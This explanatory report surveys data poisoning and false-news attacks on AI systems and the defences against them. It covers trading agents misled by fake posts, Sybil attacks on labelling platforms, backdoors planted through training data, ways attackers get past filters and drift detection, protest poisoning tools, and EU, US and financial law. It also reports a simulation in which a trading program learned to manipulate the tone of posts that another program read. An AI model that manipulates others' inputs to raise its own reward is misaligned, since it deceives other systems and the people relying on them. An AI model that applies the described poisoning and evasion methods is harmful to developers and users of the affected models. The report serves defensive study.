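If thousands of agents read the same feed and use similar models, one false post could make many of them place the same trade within seconds. *Fake News, Real Crashes* argues that this could set off a wider fall, because each sale lowers the price and triggers more automatic sales. Human traders are more likely to disagree about a story, so some will buy when others sell.

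This is an inference from tests on separate agents. The researchers did not simulate a market in which many agents trade together and move the price, and they don't know how many real agents read the same sources. A thousand agents of the size they tested would place orders worth $16 million, at $16,000 each, which would matter much more for a small company than for Apple.

The best evidence that trading agents react alike to false news is that the same set of false headlines worked on models from three companies. But similar success rates don't show that the models make the same mistakes. If two agents each change their trade in response to 60% of false stories, the overlap is only 36% of stories if their errors are independent, but 60% if the same stories mislead both. *Fake News, Real Crashes* doesn't report this overlap, which researchers could calculate from the individual decisions.

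Agents would also react less alike if they had different holdings and trading rules. In one test on five stocks, false items changed 70% of an agent's decisions when it was told to trade aggressively and 28% when it was told to be conservative. Agents that check the news at different times would spread their orders out, and other traders could profit by buying from agents that had sold too cheaply.

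If many trading agents reacted strongly to the same post, an attacker could profit by buying shares, spreading a positive story and selling to the agents that bought in response. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, describes a similar case in a simulated market, where one program could trade and also choose the tone of posts that another program read before trading. Byrd had programmed the first program only to increase the value of its portfolio, and it learned to increase its profit by manipulating the tone of the posts.

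### Source checks

A trading agent could require confirmation from an independent source before acting on a major story. *Fake News, Real Crashes* proposes this but doesn't test it. The sources would have to be truly independent, because several accounts or news sites can copy the same false claim. Waiting for a second report also delays the trade, and much of the profit from news goes to whoever trades first.

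Another proposal is for the agent to act only on claims that the company has signed, such as those in an official filing. This would keep the agent from trading on most invented stories about resignations or takeovers, but the agent would also ignore true reports that the company has not confirmed, such as the first reports of its chief executive's arrest, which are unlikely to come from the company.

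The agent could instead trade on an unconfirmed story but limit the size of the order. With $20,000 available and a limit of 10%, the agent could spend $2,000 on a false story instead of about $16,000. The limit has to apply to all unconfirmed stories together, or an attacker could get around it by posting ten. It also has to be enforced by ordinary software outside the language model, where a persuasive story can't influence it.

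In 2013, a false tweet about explosions came from the Associated Press's own account, so a trading program that checked only the source would have accepted it. A program that also checked other agencies' reports would have found no confirmation of the explosions, which was a reason to wait.

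## Technical limits on a contributor's influence

Developers rarely know which contributions are false, so many defences limit how much any one contributor can change. Developers can limit the number of accounts a person holds, the trust each account gets or the effect of each training example. They can also search the finished dataset for poison and delete it. Cinà and colleagues count more than 70 proposed defences for image recognition alone. All four approaches can also shut out honest people, especially newcomers, anonymous contributors and minorities.

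### The cost of an extra account

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that getting false data into a training set can be as easy as creating a new user account. Charging for accounts makes a Sybil attack more expensive, but the total cost also depends on how a platform assigns work.

Suppose 1,000 honest workers label items, with five labels per item. If workers choose their own items, an attacker with three accounts can control any item he reaches early enough. If the platform assigns items at random, he needs about 1,000 accounts for an even chance of supplying at least three of the five labels on one chosen item. If the platform charges $5 per account, random assignment raises the cost of the attack from $15 to $5,000, but the honest workers also pay $5,000 in total. A refundable deposit is fairer, though it still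 excludes people who can't spare the money. Either charge deters an attacker only if the attack is worth less than the accounts cost, and the $21,398 profit on the Paris temperature bet was more than four times the price of 1,000 accounts.

A platform can ask for a phone number or an identity document, on the assumption that one person can't easily get many. The black market in accounts that Bursztein describes suggests that people often can. Verification also doesn't stop real people who agree to lie together, and it excludes people without documents and those with good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting a fault in her company's product.

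Some platforms ignore contributions from new accounts for a while. This stops attackers who won't wait, but others can register early or buy old accounts. It also excludes honest newcomers, who may be the only eyewitnesses to a sudden event. A patient attacker can get around rate limits too. With a limit of ten posts a day, one account would need only 25 days to publish 250 documents, enough for the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests. A limit on each internet address also restricts honest people who share one, such as students on a university network.

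None of these measures helps much with text from the open web, because the developer doesn't run the sites where people post.

### Test questions and reputation

A requester can hide questions with known answers among the tasks and dismiss anyone who gets too many wrong. These tests catch workers who click at random, but they are much weaker against an attacker who lies on only a few items.

Suppose each worker answers 200 items, of which 20 are hidden tests, and the pass mark is 80%. A careless worker who is wrong 30% of the time will get about 14 tests right and fail. If the tests are spread at random, an attacker who lies on five items and answers the rest correctly has a 59% chance that none of his lies will fall on a test. If one does, he still scores 95%. If the tests don't cover the subject he is targeting, he runs no risk of failing them.

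An attacker with many accounts can also identify the tests. If ordinary items go to five workers each, an item that appears in six of the attacker's accounts must be a test. Requesters therefore need a steady supply of new test questions with reliable answers.

Reputation systems carry a worker's record from one job to the next, on the assumption that honest workers will stay honest. An account with 500 accepted answers that then submits five lies still has a 99% record, even if the requester discovers all five. Earning that record takes time, but a paid platform pays the attacker for the 500 honest answers. The truth-discovery attackers that Fang and colleagues studied earned their weight in a similar way. A developer can cap each account's weight so that none can control an item alone, but the cap also limits honest specialists.

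Reputation systems are especially unfair to minorities when they accept only answers that agree with the majority. Suppose a fifth of workers honestly find a certain kind of remark insulting. If one of these workers labels such remarks with four randomly chosen colleagues, the majority will disagree with her on about 82% of them. Her reputation then falls, and in a weighted system her view counts for less the next time. Hidden tests have the same effect if the requester writes the answer key from the majority's point of view.

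### One poisoned example, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of each example without judging whether it is true. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote on every new input. Each example belongs to only one part, so a poisoned example can change only one model's vote.

The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on the example itself. Levine and Feizi add up a picture's pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder to choose the part. If the developer assigned pictures to parts in turn, one inserted picture could move all the later ones into different parts and affect every model.

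Suppose that 1,000 models vote on a picture, 620 for "cat" and 380 for "dog". Each vote that the attacker turns from "cat" to "dog" reduces the gap by two:

(620 − 380) ÷ 2 = 120

A contributor who adds 120 poisoned examples in 120 different parts can at best produce a tie at 500 votes each. The tie-breaking rule determines whether he needs one more. Changing an existing example can affect two votes, because the new version may belong to a different part, so about 60 changes could be enough.

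The guarantee holds however well the attacker designs the poison, because the calculation assumes that one example can change a model's vote. The developer does need some idea of how many examples an attacker could supply. The guarantee also applies equally to wrong and right answers.

The table shows results for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the number of changes that provably leave the vote correct for half of the test pictures.

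| Dataset | What the attacker changes | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Inserts or removes examples | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Inserts or removes examples | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inserts or removes examples | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inserts or removes examples | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
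| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Splitting the training data into more parts allows a larger gap between the votes, but each model learns from less data. With 250 parts, a CIFAR-10 model sees only 200 pictures and is right about 35% of the time on its own. The results are much better when the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn visual features from all the pictures and use just the labels in its own part. This version suits a developer who collected the pictures and hired strangers to label them. It offers no guarantee if the pictures may be poisoned.

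The assumption that one false label can change a model's vote is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many false labels each model can withstand. If ten models vote seven to three, an attacker needs to change two or three votes. If changing each vote takes 40 false labels, the attacker needs at least 80. On CIFAR-10, ten models with this calculation withstood up to 26.5% more false labels than 1,000 models without it. Training ten models also takes far less computation. However, the main results apply to infinitely wide neural networks, a mathematical idealisation that makes the exact calculation possible.

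Partition voting also limits what honest people can teach a model. If 50 speakers of a rare dialect contribute one sentence each, they can affect at most 50 of the 1,000 votes, the same limit that applies to 50 attackers. A developer could assign all of one account's contributions to the same part, so that each account affects only one vote. But this would limit prolific experts as well as attackers, and an attacker could respond by opening more accounts.

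### Why large language models can't easily use the vote

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to make accurate predictions, no defence can tolerate more than about N ÷ n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. The paper argues that partition voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if each part uses the most data-efficient learner. The conjecture has not been proved in general, but it suggests why the defence suits simple tasks better than hard ones.

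A common rule of thumb is to train a language model on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. If a developer split those tokens into 1,000 parts and trained a separate model on each, each part would have 260 million tokens. That is enough for a model with only 13 million parameters, which is far too small to be a useful assistant. A vote among the 1,000 models would not supply the knowledge that each of them lacks.

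Voting is also harder with text than with labels. Two good answers to the same question rarely use exactly the same words, so a vote on whole answers may have no clear winner. The models can vote on one token at a time instead, but each vote must then finish before any model can generate the next token. Changing a single token also changes the context for all the tokens after it.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted the method to fine-tuning, which needs much less data. They divided 50,000 examples of requests paired with suitable software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared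 with 40% for the model before tuning. But on one graphics processor, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware.

All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor planted during pretraining could affect every vote.

The guarantees were much weaker for preference tuning with 20 parts. The standard vote guaranteed an average of about six tokens at the start of a reply against one poisoned example, and half a token or less against nine. Ghitu and Wicker obtained longer guarantees when they asked only whether an attacker could produce a particular harmful text, because some harmful replies are easier to rule out than all changes.

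The vote performed better in a real attack than these guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker used the method of Fu and colleagues to poison a tenth of the preference data so that models would mention Tesla. The attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single small model and 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models. One reason may be that each voting model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which would matter if the attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

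### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect personal data, but it also limits the effect of poison. The developer adds random noise during training or to the finished model, so that no single example can change the result much. A training procedure has ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set of possible models,

P(a model in the set, from dataset 1) ≤ e^ε × P(a model in the set, from dataset 2)

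A smaller ε gives stronger protection and usually requires more noise. If k examples differ, the factor e^ε applies k times:

P(harmful model with k poisoned examples) ≤ e^(kε) × P(harmful model without poison)

If ε is 0.1 and clean training produces a harmful model in 0.01% of runs, ten poisoned examples can raise that probability to at most 0.027%, and 50 can raise it to at most 1.5%. With 100, the formula's limit exceeds 100%, so it offers no protection.

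Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove a similar result for an attacker who tries to bring a model close to one he has chosen. With k poisoned examples, he can't reduce the average distance between the two models below e^(−kε) times its original value, where ε is the privacy parameter. To reduce it to a tenth, he needs at least 24 poisoned examples when ε is 0.1, but may need as few as three when ε is 1.

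Developers of neural networks usually settle for a weaker form of differential privacy, which allows a small extra probability, δ, on top of the e^ε limit. Under this form, Ma and colleagues' theory no longer rules out an attacker fully reaching his goal with a finite number of examples. In their experiments, attacks worked once the attacker could poison enough data, but they did less damage than the theory allows. The real protection may be better than the guarantee, or a stronger attack may still be possible.

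The noise also makes it harder for the model to learn from rare but honest examples. The limit on how much a few attackers can influence the model applies equally to the same number of patients with an unusual disease. The usual guarantee limits the influence of each example, so a developer who wants to limit each person's influence has to treat all of that person's contributions as one unit.

### Filters and attackers who know them

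A filter removes training examples that look unusual, on the assumption that poisoned examples will be among them. Koh and colleagues tested five kinds of filter on simple linear classifiers. One removes examples far from their class average, another those far from their nearest neighbours, and a third those that a model trained on all the data fits badly.

Older attacks failed against these filters, so the researchers designed new attacks to get past them. An attacker can defeat the nearest-neighbour filter by placing his poisoned examples close together. If the filter measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, six nearly identical examples are enough, because each has five close neighbours. To get past the other filters, the attacker searches for the most damaging examples that still fall within the permitted limits. He can also influence those limits to some extent, because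 the developer calculates them from data that includes the poison.

With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%, and raised the error of a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative from 12% to 29%. These are worst-case results, because the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the developer's procedure. An ordinary contributor knows much less, though some filters for web text are public. The experiments also did not include human readers, who might have found some of the poisoned examples strange.

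Koh and colleagues' filters discard a fixed share of each class, such as the most unusual 5%. In a dataset of 10,000 messages, that removes 500 even when nobody is attacking. These are likely to include messages in minority languages or on rare subjects, and a model trained without them may treat similar messages as spam.

### Auditing labels

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied a harder case, a backdoor that the attacker plants with false labels alone, leaving the training pictures unaltered. The attack, called FLIP, first trains models on pictures that contain a trigger. It then searches for false labels on ordinary pictures that make a new model develop in a similar way. Changing 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, or 3%, made a model classify 99.7% of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the picture.

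An audit can compare each picture's label with the labels of the most similar pictures. It measures similarity using features, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each picture. Many existing defences take these features from the model trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam also tried DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels.

When dogs were mislabelled as cats, the neighbour check on the poisoned model's features gave a false label a higher suspicion score than a correct one only 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same check was right 96.7% of the time on DINOv2's features and 99.5% on features from a model trained on the correct labels. The 99.5% result is strong evidence that the poison had damaged the poisoned model's features. Training had taught that model to treat the mislabelled dogs as cats, so they no longer stood out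 from the images correctly labelled as cats.

The researchers then compared each picture with the average features of every class, deleted the most suspicious ones and trained new models. The table compares this audit with SPECTRE, an existing defence that uses the poisoned model's features.

| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
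| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | DINOv2 audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | DINOv2 audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The audit removed the truck attack but only part of the dog attack. Two other attacks between similar classes also kept a success rate of about 24%. No truck looks enough like a deer for the false label to agree with most of its neighbours, but 265 dogs look enough like cats for this to happen. The low success rate on trucks is therefore due to how easily trucks can be told apart from deer.

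The audit would have to delete only 69 correctly labelled pictures to catch 90% of the false truck labels, while SPECTRE would have to delete 8,555. A developer would need to know which labels were false to stop at exactly that point. In the experiment that produced the table, at least 1,481 of the 2,981 deleted pictures had correct labels, because the attacker had changed only 1,500 labels.

A better detection score also didn't always produce a safer model. By the measure used above, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, scored 95.9% on the dog attack, slightly better than the audit's 95.1%. But after deletion, the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time on its model, compared with 25.7% on the audit's. The score covers the whole ranking, whereas only the most suspicious examples are deleted.

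When an attacker who knew how the audit worked chose labels that would pass it, the audit found only 1.4% of them, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5%. But evading an audit forced the attacker to use less effective labels. These attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when no labels were deleted, compared with 94.7% for the original attack. The attacker could choose which labels to change but not what to change them to, so one who could adapt both to the audit might do better.

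Dey and Islam used one dataset and one type of network. DINOv2 was trained on web pictures similar to those in CIFAR-10, so it may be much less useful for medical scans or satellite images. Trying the method takes little extra time, since the whole procedure took about 8% longer than training the model once.

A label audit relies on similar examples having similar labels. This fails when a doctor spots an early tumour in a scan that looks normal, or when a minority honestly judge a joke differently. Deleting their labels makes the dataset more consistent, but it reduces accuracy in the first case and hides a real disagreement in the second. A developer could ask people to review the suspicious labels instead. At ten seconds each, 2,981 pictures would take about eight hours. If an audit flagged the same share of the five billion pictures in LAION-5B, reviewers would have 300 million to check.

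## Laws, standards and data governance

A developer has little reason to pay for a data review if the errors will mostly harm other people. Laws can change this by making developers legally responsible for their data. They can also place duties on organizations that maintain shared datasets, such as LAION, or punish contributors who supply false data. Developers are easy to find, but they may not know which data are false. Contributors who knowingly supply false data are often anonymous and may live in another country.

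### The EU's rules for developers

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed data requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers must have suitable practices for "data collection processes and the origin of data", and for labelling, cleaning and aggregation. The data must also be representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Commission's plain-language summary, which has no legal force, leaves out the words "to the best extent possible".

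Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias. It doesn't mention poisoning, but a false label is an error and so comes under the article's general duty to limit errors in data. That duty gives little protection against a targeted attack, because such an attack barely changes a dataset's error rate.

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, names data poisoning and requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Developers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data, pretrained components and a finished model's inputs.

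Both quoted phrases are open to interpretation. A developer could claim that measures against poisoning are not appropriate for data from a trusted supplier. A developer might also argue that the paragraph covers only break-ins, because crowdworkers are authorised to submit labels, though not false ones. The broader reading seems better because the sentence on data poisoning doesn't mention authorisation, and the narrower reading would exclude many attacks that researchers call poisoning.

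The Act's list of high-risk uses includes biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Bank of Finland names two in finance: judging people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Trading agents are not on the list, and the entry on creditworthiness excludes fraud detection. Article 15 would therefore require a bank to protect its credit-scoring model against poisoning, but not necessarily its trading model.

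The requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act don't apply yet, so no authority can fine a developer for breaching them. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The European Commission had proposed changes after consultations revealed "implementation challenges" that could jeopardise key provisions. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

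Large language models come under separate rules that have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful of these models but doesn't specify how much planted web text a developer's filters must catch. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

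### Whether an inspector could verify resistance

An inspector can easily check whether a developer has followed a procedure. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness tests. A developer could answer yes to both and still have a backdoored model, because the tests are unlikely to include a trigger that only the attacker knows.

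Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks, cite a proof that backdoors look the same as natural features of the data unless the defender makes some assumption about the attack, so an inspector can't certify that a model is free of every possible backdoor. They also cite a result showing that defence against poisoning aimed at a whole subgroup of inputs is impossible in general.

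She could still test for particular attacks. For example, she could add known false examples to a copy of the training data, count how many the developer's checks remove, train a model on the remaining data and measure the attack success rate. The developer would have to pay for the extra training, which is reasonable for a small credit-scoring model but expensive for a large language model. A credit-scoring model might also be small enough for partition voting.

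This test covers only attacks the inspector has thought of. Koh and colleagues' filters stopped older attacks but failed against new ones, so a pass could soon be out of date. Zeng and colleagues add that researchers have tested many defences for financial AI only on simplified benchmarks, not under real operating conditions.

A technical standard could make the duty clearer by specifying what an attacker is assumed to know, how many examples they can add and how often they may succeed. Without these details, "resilient" could mean almost anything. European standards bodies have a joint AI committee, JTC 21. Davenport, who convenes one of its working groups, goes through the requirements of Article 10 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. A standard that only turned those requirements into a list of documents would be easy to audit, but it would not settle how well a system must resist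 poisoning.

### Advice from security agencies

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK jointly published non-binding advice, *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice.

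Of the advice's ten general recommendations, the most relevant to poisoning is to use reliable sources and record provenance, meaning where each item came from and how it has changed since. The agencies recommend a signed database in which users can add entries but can't secretly alter old ones. They also recommend that anyone who revises a dataset sign the revision, and that organisations assess their risks regularly.

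Most of the other recommendations, such as encryption, access controls and secure deletion, protect data against intruders but don't stop a crowdworker from submitting a false label through the proper form. A later chapter of the advice addresses poisoned data more directly, suggesting removing unusual examples, comparing claims with other sources and combining several models' outputs by vote.

Two of its suggestions look doubtful. One is to add more clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. This may help against a general loss of quality, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that it protects poorly against a backdoor.

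The NSA document also gives a rule of thumb for telling an attack from data drift, the natural change in a system's inputs over time. Under this rule, slow changes in performance are more likely to be drift, and abrupt ones an attack. A patient attacker can exploit this by adding poison gradually, and a backdoor may not change measured performance at all.

Provenance records can't show that an item is true. The agencies quote a warning to this effect about content credentials, which are signed records attached to media files. Provenance records are more useful for limiting how long an attack lasts than for preventing one. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", which traces a model's bad behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. If the developer also knows who supplied those examples, it can look for other poison from the same source.

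NIST's catalogue is voluntary too, and NIST states that it creates no legal standard. It gives each type of attack a name and a code so that customers, suppliers and investigators can refer to the same thing. It sets no acceptable level of risk, because NIST considers that to depend on the use. Its index has no separate entry for information injection. The nearest is indirect prompt injection, in which attackers control documents that a model reads.

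### Poisoned feeds in finance

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes data poisoning in its AI governance framework. It warns that banks depend on outside feeds for market prices, credit references and anti-money-laundering watchlists, and may not notice if a supplier's data are corrupt. It also warns that fraudsters could gradually feed misleading transactions to a system that keeps learning, until it accepts fraudulent ones.

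The FINOS entry describes these risks but sets no controls. A bank would have to turn it into specific rules, such as comparing two suppliers' prices or keeping new transactions out of training until staff have checked a sample. Watchlists are harder to check than prices, because two suppliers may have copied the same false entry, and wrongly removing a name could be as harmful as wrongly adding one.

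Some rules limit the damage from bad data without requiring anyone to check whether the data are true. Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers with direct access to a market to have automatic controls that block orders above set financial limits. These controls work equally well whether an order results from a false headline, a corrupt price feed or a programming error. But brokers set a separate limit for each customer, so thousands of small accounts may still be able to place the same bad trade.

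### Who pays for a clean dataset

The agencies also advise curators, who publish shared datasets, to publish content hashes, download the data again from time to time, inspect anything that has changed, and remove or flag it if its content is different. When they publish a dataset, curators should also certify, as far as they can, that it contains nothing malicious. For collections like Wikipedia, the agencies recommend taking snapshots in random order or freezing edits until reviewers have checked them.

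Computing a hash takes little work once the file is on the curator's computer, but inspecting changes can take far more. Carlini and colleagues found that 183 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed by a strict measure. Looking at each one for ten seconds would take over 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person. Software could first filter out harmless changes such as recompression, but checking the rest would still be a large burden for a non-profit that gives the dataset away.

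The companies that train on the data get most of the benefit, and each would prefer that another company pay for the checks. Lohn compares this with OpenSSL, free encryption software maintained by a handful of volunteers. In 2014 a flaw in OpenSSL left at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites vulnerable. In 2021 Lohn proposed that the US Congress authorise grants to secure shared datasets, models and code, as it had already done for other cybersecurity work.

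Lohn also proposed that US defence and intelligence agencies list the datasets, models and code libraries on which critical systems depend most. A trusted body would then keep checked copies, with NIST setting the criteria. All users could then rely on one careful inspection. This approach suits a fixed collection such as ImageNet much better than news or prices, which would be out of date before the checks were finished. If the inspectors missed a backdoor, users might also trust the official copy too much.

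To improve detection, he suggested public contests and government "red teams", groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The only contest he had found for detecting tampered pretrained models was TrojAI, which used simple image models. His most ambitious proposal was an international dialogue about targets that states should leave alone, beginning with data for self-driving cars. An agreement might deter a government that expected others to identify it as the attacker, but it would not affect spammers or individual protesters.

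Strict provenance rules could favour large companies. The agencies advise organisations that can't afford to check web-crawled data not to use it for now, and advise buyers to consider demanding formal certificates from dataset and model suppliers. A large company can license data and employ people to document it, while a volunteer project may depend on anonymous contributors and have nobody who could safely sign a certificate. Lohn wants grants to help identify trusted contributors, which could also make it harder for newcomers to take part.

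The opposing argument is that small projects need protection more, because the same amount of poisoned data makes up a larger share of a small dataset. Outsiders can also inspect open datasets, an advantage that certificates can't replace. Graf and colleagues could study how comments get into training data because developers had published their filters, and nobody outside a closed company could have repeated the work on its private data.

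The AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for data governance, not the volunteer who published a dataset. This is fairer, because the provider knows what the system is for and usually earns money from it. But providers may try to pass the duty back by demanding certificates from every supplier. A certificate that covers only what the agencies call "known compromised data" also gives no assurance about poison that nobody has discovered. It would be better for commercial users to pay for checks and share the results with the curator.

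### False orders and false news

Market-manipulation law applies directly to contributors. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans orders that give false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument. It also bans people from spreading false information that has this effect, including online, if they knew or should have known it was false. US law has banned spoofing by name in futures markets since 2010. For shares, US authorities rely on general bans on manipulation and fraud, including the SEC's Rule 10b-5 against false statements connected with buying or selling securities.

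None of these rules depends on whether a person or a program reads the false signal, so they should also cover attacks on trading agents. Authorities have enforced them in similar cases. In 2015 a US jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader who used a program to place large orders and quickly cancel them. In the same year the SEC charged James Craig, a Scottish trader, over false tweets about two companies. He had posted them from accounts that imitated well-known research firms, and one company's shares fell 28% before the exchange halted trading.

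Neither case involved poisoned training data, and the Paris investigation into the Polymarket bets concerns possible tampering with a sensor.

These laws are easier to enforce than a ban on false web comments would be, because a manipulator normally has to trade to make money, and his broker keeps a record. Investigators can look for accounts that profited from the price movement. This would be harder if someone poisoned a model months before trading against it, because investigators would have to show that the model learned the false claim, that it traded because of it and that the attacker intended this. The laws also don't help when the planted text is about a war or a brand of car and has no connection with a market.

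### Labels, fake accounts and computer-misuse law

Computer-misuse laws deal mainly with people who enter systems without permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding one's authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his access when he searched a database in exchange for a bribe, because he was entitled to use that database. A crowdworker who submits false labels is in a similar position, since he misuses access that the requester gave him.

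The same law also bans knowingly sending information to a computer and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. It defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data or a system. A prosecutor could argue that false labels impair data in this way, but the defendant could reply that the requester invited the labels and never promised to accept them unchecked.

A 2013 EU directive makes it a crime to enter data intentionally and without right if this seriously hinders or interrupts an information system. An attack that ruins a spam filter might meet that test, but a backdoor might not if the model still works normally for almost everyone.

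Platforms can act against data poisoning without proving a crime. Their terms of use often ban fake accounts and false reports, so they can close an account and discard its contributions. They may also be able to sue for breach of contract, though this is hardly worthwhile if the user is anonymous and has no money. A developer who later downloads the poisoned data usually has no agreement with the contributor, so can't rely on those terms.

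### Poison on one's own pages

The law is least settled for people who poison their own work in protest. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, an article in a Spanish regional newspaper, describes a debate about whether such sabotage is legitimate and whether those who carry it out might be liable if the altered model harms someone else. The article cites no case on either point.

An artist who uses Nightshade has a fairly strong defence, because she changes only her own pictures and has never offered them as training data. A website owner who sends Poison Fountain's false text to crawlers also controls his site, and the crawler requested the page. But the project's stated aim of sabotaging models would make it easier to prove that he intended damage. Someone who uploads faulty code to a public repository has an even weaker defence, because other programmers may use the code directly.

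The protesters usually argue that the developer took the material without asking and should bear the risk. This is persuasive when only the developer loses money, but much less so for a patient whose hospital uses the damaged model, because the patient took nothing. The patient would still have to show that a particular page, among perhaps billions, caused the model's mistake, and the same error could have come from an honest but mistaken author.

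The patient would probably do better to sue the company that supplied the model. A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply to new products from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If defective software injures someone, the manufacturer owes the victim no less because a third party also contributed to the harm. The manufacturer might try to recover the money from whoever poisoned the data, if it could find them. The directive covers injury and damage to property but not trading losses alone.

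A protester could lower the legal risk by stating openly that a site contains altered material, because a developer who ignored a clear notice could hardly claim to have been deceived. The notice would also help developers filter the material out. That would suit an artist who only wants them to leave her pictures alone, but it would defeat the purpose of Poison Fountain.
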